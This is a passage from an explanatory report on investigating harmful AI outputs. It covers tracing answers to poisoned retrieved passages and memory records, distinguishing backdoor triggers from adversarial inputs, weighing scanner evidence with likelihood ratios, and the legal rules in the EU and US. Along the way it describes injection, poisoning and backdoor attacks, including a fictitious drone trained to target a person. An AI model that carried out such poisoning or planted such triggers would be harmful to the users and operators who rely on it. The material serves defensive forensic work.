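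In another test, the attacker split each instruction into four parts and scattered them through a document. When AttnTrace flagged five passages, they included 77% to 87% of the planted ones. Flagging ten raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the ten were not planted.

### Tracing an answer to the exact words

A mostly true passage may contain one planted sentence. Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact planted words. Suppose a chatbot answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia after receiving three passages. The first correctly gives Canberra as the capital, the second describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and the third contains the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney".

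While the application runs normally, RAGCharacter logs the retrieved passages, the full input, the answer, and where each passage begins and ends. After a complaint, it masks the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and runs the model again. If the answer does not change, the tool masks whole passages, then sentences in the most suspicious passage, then phrases, and finally shortens the masked text as far as it can. Before this last stage, it tests at most 5 passages, 5 sentences and 12 phrases in each round. It only needs to query the model, so it also works with closed models.

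Cui and Liu measured accuracy by counting characters. On the easier of two datasets, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.86 and 0.98 for the five attacks, and at most 13% of the highlighted characters were highlighted by mistake. On the harder dataset, F1 was between 0.69 and 0.96, and up to 23% were highlighted by mistake. Methods that flag whole passages did far worse, partly because they were not built to pick out words.

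The tests probably favour RAGCharacter because they counted only cases in which the model's answer matched a planted answer, and the tool begins by searching for the answer's exact words. An attacker could paraphrase the false claim or spread it over several passages. Cui and Liu list reliance on matching words and scattered poison as limitations, and leave attackers who adapt to the tool for future work.

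RAGCharacter also keeps the retrieved passages fixed. This is appropriate for finding what caused the logged answer, but not for checking a repair. After the owner removes the planted sentence, the search may retrieve different passages, including another copy of the lie. The investigator should therefore also test the repaired store with a fresh search.

An agent may have read the harmful text many steps before the harmful act. For example, it might read a web page, write a summary to its memory and send money an hour later based on that summary. *AgentTracer* (2026) aims to find the source of the injected text and reconstruct the chain of actions that followed. An investigator can do this only if the agent's software recorded each step.

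Finding the text that caused an output does not show that anyone meant harm. In 2024, Google's search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model drew on a joke from Reddit. Traceback would correctly identify the joke as the cause, but the person who wrote it had not attacked anyone. The edit history of a document store can show who added a passage and when. An instruction in invisible letters is much harder to explain innocently than a wrong fact.

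### Telling an adversarial input from an error or a trigger

A log entry may show a picture with a small odd patch and a wrong answer. The patch could be an adversarial alteration, a backdoor trigger, or irrelevant dirt on the lens of a camera whose picture the model would have misread anyway. The three usually behave differently in further tests:

| Test | Ordinary error | Adversarial input | Backdoor trigger |
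|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the patch | Still wrong | Right | Right |
| Copy the patch into other pictures that the model classifies confidently | Few answers change | Usually few change | Most change to the attacker's answer |
| Run the picture on a separately trained model | Often wrong if the picture is hard | Sometimes wrong | Right, unless that model has the same backdoor |

The second test should include stop signs that score well above zero. In the linear example, the attacker's alteration lowers every picture's score by 2.0, so it would also fool the classifier on any other stop sign that scored below +2.0. An investigator who tested only such borderline pictures might mistake the alteration for a backdoor trigger. A stop sign that scored +8 would still be classified correctly after the alteration, but a strong backdoor could change even that answer. The investigator should also copy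 a random patch of the same size into the same pictures, to learn how many answers change merely because something covers part of the picture.

A weak backdoor can look like an adversarial input in this test. In Oygenblik and colleagues' memory experiment, the triggers rarely worked on some of the traffic-sign models. If a trigger works on 10% of pictures, there is a 12% chance that it will fail on all 20 pictures in a test, so the investigator should test several hundred.

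The third test is more informative when the other, separately trained model makes the same mistake, because a backdoor in the deployed model is then probably not needed to explain it. Investigators learn little if the other model gets the picture right, since many adversarial inputs do not transfer between models. In Kuppa and colleagues' first attempts, at most 17% did.

For a language model, the investigator can test the suspicious text in other conversations and on other models. A readable instruction that misleads several unrelated models is probably injected text. A meaningless string that affects only the deployed model suggests a backdoor or a poisoned chat template. However, attackers can also optimize such a string to steer one particular model, as Wang and colleagues did when testing AttnTrace.

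A trigger can exist without any change to the weights. In the AgentPoison attack, the attacker plants false records in an agent's memory, and the agent retrieves them when a request contains a certain phrase. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this attack and four variants on an agent that handles health records. The attacks worked 74% to 93% of the time, and the texts TracLLM flagged included at least 98% of the planted records. In a replay that keeps the agent's memory, the phrase would have the same effect as a backdoor trigger, so the investigator should also run the request with an empty memory. If the phrase then has no effect, the planted records are the more likely cause, and the investigator should look for whoever wrote them.

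## Weighing the findings and reporting them

An investigation often ends with several partial findings, none of which proves the cause alone. The hospital's investigator may have an alarm from a backdoor scanner, an odd value in the failing records and a suspicious login, each of which could have an innocent explanation. The investigator must judge how strongly these findings together support a cause, then explain that judgment to people who may sue, dismiss or prosecute someone.

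### Combining two findings

Suppose the scanner flags 95% of models that have a backdoor and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. When it flags the hospital's classifier, the chance of a backdoor depends on these rates and on how common backdoors are in models like this one. If 1% of them have a backdoor, then out of 10,000 such models, 100 have one and 9,900 are clean. The scanner flags 95 of the backdoored models and 495 of the clean ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct. The chance that the hospital's classifier has a backdoor is therefore about 16%, not 95%.

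The same calculation is easier to extend when written with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(finding if there is a backdoor) / P(finding if there is none)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. For the alarm it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%.

Suppose the investigator then notices that the failing records share a rare value. If this happens in 40% of cases with a backdoor and 2% of cases without one, the finding is 20 times more likely under a backdoor. If it is also independent of the scan, the odds rise to 380 to 99, and the probability of a backdoor rises to 380 / 479 = 79%.

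The 2% may be too low, because "no backdoor" covers several causes. An attacker who fools a sound model with adversarial inputs may also leave a rare value in every failing record. Suppose such attacks make up a tenth of the cases without a backdoor and leave such a value 40% of the time, while the other cases do so 1% of the time. The average across cases without a backdoor is then 4.9% instead of 2%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 20 to about 8 and the probability of a backdoor from 79% to 61%.

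### Findings that are not independent

The likelihood ratios of two findings can be multiplied only if nothing besides the backdoor makes the findings more likely to occur together. Two scans of the same weights often fail to meet this condition. If the classifier accidentally learned to associate blank fields with surgery, that shortcut could set off both scanners.

Suppose a second scanner has the same error rates and also raises an alarm. If the scans are independent, the odds of a backdoor are 19 × 19 to 99, or a 78% chance. But suppose tests show that, among models the first scanner flagged, the second flags 98% of the backdoored ones and 60% of the clean ones. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.6, and the probability of a backdoor rises from 16% to 24%.

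An investigator can measure this overlap by running both scanners on the same clean models. If each scanner has a false-alarm rate of 5%, 200 clean models would produce about ten false alarms per scanner, enough to notice if most of them are on the same models.

Evidence from outside the model, such as a paper chart or a firewall log, is more likely to be independent, but its strength also depends on how the investigator searched for it. If an investigator searches a log for 500 possible triggers, and each has a 1% chance of matching by coincidence, about five will match. Reporting only the best match makes it look much stronger than it is.

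### Choosing a prior probability

The starting figure of 1%, the prior probability, is hard to justify because there seems to be no published collection of solved cases in which to count how often each cause occurs.

Other figures can make compromised models seem rarer or more common than they are. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models in more than 3.2 million repositories, but it looked only for tampering with the files. Most of the models it scanned had not misbehaved, so a model that has suddenly started to fail deserves more suspicion than that rate suggests. Laboratory tests overstate the rate. In the fixed-reply test of Microsoft's scanner, 41 of the 54 models had a backdoor because the researchers had chosen them that way.

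The owner's own history may help a little. If the hospital investigated 30 earlier failures and none came from an attack, the true share of attacks could still be anywhere from zero to about 10%. It is therefore better to show the result for several priors than to defend one:

| Probability of a backdoor beforehand | After the scanner's alarm | After the alarm and the shared value |
|---|---|---|
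| 0.1% | 2% | 28% |
| 1% | 16% | 79% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

The manager's 95% would be right only if half of all such models had a backdoor.

The scanner's error rates are uncertain too. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. At that rate, and with a detection rate of 88%, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 4.4 and would raise a prior of 1% to about 4%.

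An investigator must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they set the prior at 10% because the failing records share a rare value, they must not raise the probability again later because of that value.

### Four separate conclusions

Even certainty about a backdoor would not settle who is to blame. A report can reach four conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
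|---|---|---|
| The model was altered | Its weights differ from those of a trusted copy | The owner may have authorized the change |
| The alteration caused the harm | The failure disappears when the investigator reverses the alteration | Staff may have ignored the bad output, so the harm had another cause |
| Someone did it deliberately | Disguised code, false records, messages or a motive | It may have been a mistake or an authorized test |
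| A named person did it | Login records, the person's devices, messages or payments | Someone may have stolen the account |

Suppose the investigator is 95% sure that false records altered the surgery classifier. If they did, there is a 90% chance that this caused the deaths. If it did, there is a 70% chance that someone falsified the records on purpose. If someone did, there is a 60% chance that it was a particular clerk. The probability that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 36%. A report that accused the clerk of causing the deaths deliberately would probably be wrong, even though every step seemed more likely than not.

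Staeves and colleagues explain that training settings rarely reveal intent, because developers often try many and keep whichever works best. Attempts to hide something are better evidence of intent. For example, Mir2k compressed a trojan and added padding after it in the file, which is hard to explain as an accident.

Staeves and colleagues note that investigators can blame a person for an AI system's malicious action only if they can show what made the system take it. They expect this to matter more as systems become more complex and autonomous, because an action may no longer follow directly from anything a user typed. Deployment settings can help, since access keys and service accounts may show who was responsible for a connected service.

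### Did the AI system do it, and why?

To assign blame, Schneider and Breitinger start instead with a confirmed incident and one or more suspect AI systems. They mainly ask how likely a suspect was to make the observed decisions compared with other models, which is a likelihood ratio. They suggest that an investigator who cannot calculate this ratio look for circumstantial evidence, such as whether the suspect reacts unusually strongly to objects connected with the incident.

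In 2020 they knew of no publicly disclosed AI system designed to be malicious, so they tested the idea on a fictitious drone that drops a parcel on a person. They trained 90 image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs, with one class standing for "drop the parcel". Thirty were normal. For another 30, the attacker replaced the ordinary pictures in that class with pictures of a different target. For the last 30, the attacker added those pictures to the ordinary ones.

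| | Normal | Pictures replaced | Pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all classes | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Error rate on ordinary "drop" pictures | 40% | 99% | 42% |
| Pictures resembling the attacker's target that caused a drop | 1% | 60% | 57% |

Overall accuracy therefore did not reveal the tampering. A test of the "drop" class exposed the replacement, but not the addition. If the investigator knows that the drone saw something like the attacker's target, the last row is strong evidence of tampering, because a tampered drone is dozens of times more likely to make a drop than a normal one. This evidence would not distinguish the drone from any other that someone had altered in the same way.

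To find out why the drone dropped the parcel, the investigator has to find out what its model learned to react to. Schneider and Breitinger compared which of a model's internal units responded to different groups of pictures. The model often classified pictures resembling the attacker's target as "drop", but these pictures activated almost none of the units that ordinary "drop" pictures did. If those pictures showed the victim, that might indicate malicious intent.

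The test was easier than a real case because the investigator had to choose among only three groups of pictures, one of which was known to resemble the target. The classifiers were also wrong 44% of the time, so many drops would be ordinary mistakes. An attacker could restore the original model after the crime, and Schneider and Breitinger leave open the question of detecting such a reset.

### One incident, three levels of confidence

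In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, the financial assistant that promotes a fraudulent product eventually makes an unauthorized transaction as well. The three investigators reach conclusions of different strength:

| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the bad advice | High |
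| The financial firm | Logs, instructions, document store and tool records | A suspicious document does not reproduce the advice by itself, and the permission checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The regulator | Outputs, and whatever the firm hands over | A substitute model shows a pattern of harmful advice, but not whether the weights or the input caused it | Low |

The firm then files an incident report in which it rates its confidence in each claim separately. Its confidence is high for the poisoned examples, medium for its account of how the assistant came to act, and low for the behaviour seen from outside, because the provider has since changed the model.

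Grading claims separately is sensible, but the grades should not depend on the investigator's access alone. A regulator with good transcripts could be almost certain that the assistant recommended the product but know little about why. The provider's grade may also be too high if the provider has not confirmed the traceback by retraining the model without the suspect examples. Even a confirmed traceback would not show who planted those examples.

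The party with the best access may also have the most to lose. If the provider had declared its training data clean, it would have been clearing itself, and neither of the other parties could have checked. The firm also has a stake in the findings, because if its permission checks ran as configured and still let the unauthorized transaction through, investigators need to ask who chose that configuration.

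### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of the missing evidence compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or certain regulated products. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed most of the relevant duties. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements for supervision were running late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the new dates:

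| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control | Same dates |
| 26 | An organization that uses the system must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | Same dates |
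| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities | Formally, 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it among the exceptions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until the later dates, so the duty probably has little practical effect in December 2026. By summer 2026, the European Commission had not published its final guidance on the article.

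Once the duty takes effect, investigators will have little time. AI CERTs lists deadlines of two days after the provider learns of a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The black-box backdoor test in Oygenblik and colleagues' experiment took about two days for a single model, so a two-day report may have to leave several possible causes unresolved. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. It also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, which should discourage hasty repairs.

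The logs may still not go back far enough. The Act's usual minimum retention period is six months, so an owner who kept logs no longer than that could have no record of the first half of a year-long poisoning.

### What a US court may accept

An investigator who testifies as an expert in a US federal court must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert has to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If the testimony relies on a backdoor scan, the opposing side could ask how often the scanner makes mistakes on models like the one in dispute.

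Rule 702 does not clearly cover a scanner's output if a technician merely runs the scanner and hands over the printout (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that the printout came from the scanner, but not that the scanner's result was correct.

The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply the tests of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. During the public comment period, from August 2025 to February 2026, critics objected that the rule was too broad. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that it would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts.

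In May 2026 the committee revised the draft of Rule 707 but did not send it forward. The new version would require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output, unless there was other strong proof, such as convincing validation tests. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts invited to a meeting in October struggled to distinguish AI output from the output of ordinary software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are moving toward shelving the wider effort to write AI rules. Rule 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years.

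Courts have given investigators little guidance on tampering. Neither Staeves and colleagues nor Dehghantanha and Homayoun discuss a judgment or official inquiry that depended on whether someone had tampered with a model. The lawsuits that Staeves and colleagues list mostly concern copyright, and the Uber inquiry concerned responsibility for a crash. ByteDance's reported lawsuit against its former intern is closer to a tampering case, but the company's public statement did not set out the technical evidence. It is therefore uncertain how a judge would treat a disputed backdoor scan or a traceback to training data.

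### Judging a forensic report

The note to the revised Rule 707 lists points for judges to consider, including whether a method has worked in similar circumstances and whether the other side can examine it. Readers outside a courtroom can use the same points, along with others that matter for AI models:

1. **The right model.** Can the investigator show that the model they tested is the one that was running during the incident, and who has held the copy since?
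2. **Other causes.** Which harmless causes did the investigator test, and what evidence counted against each?
3. **Error rates.** How many sound models or innocent samples did each test flag, and were they similar to those in this case?
4. **Probability.** Which prior did the investigator use, and would a different one change the conclusion?
5. **Independence.** Could one innocent cause explain several of the findings?
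6. **Cause.** Did the investigator make the failure disappear by removing the suspected cause, and compare this with removing something else?
7. **Blame.** Does separate evidence support the claims about alteration, harm, intention and the person responsible?
8. **Missing evidence.** What could the investigator not obtain, who holds it, and does the holder have an interest in the result?
9. **Repeatability.** Can an opposing expert get the files, settings and software needed to repeat the tests?
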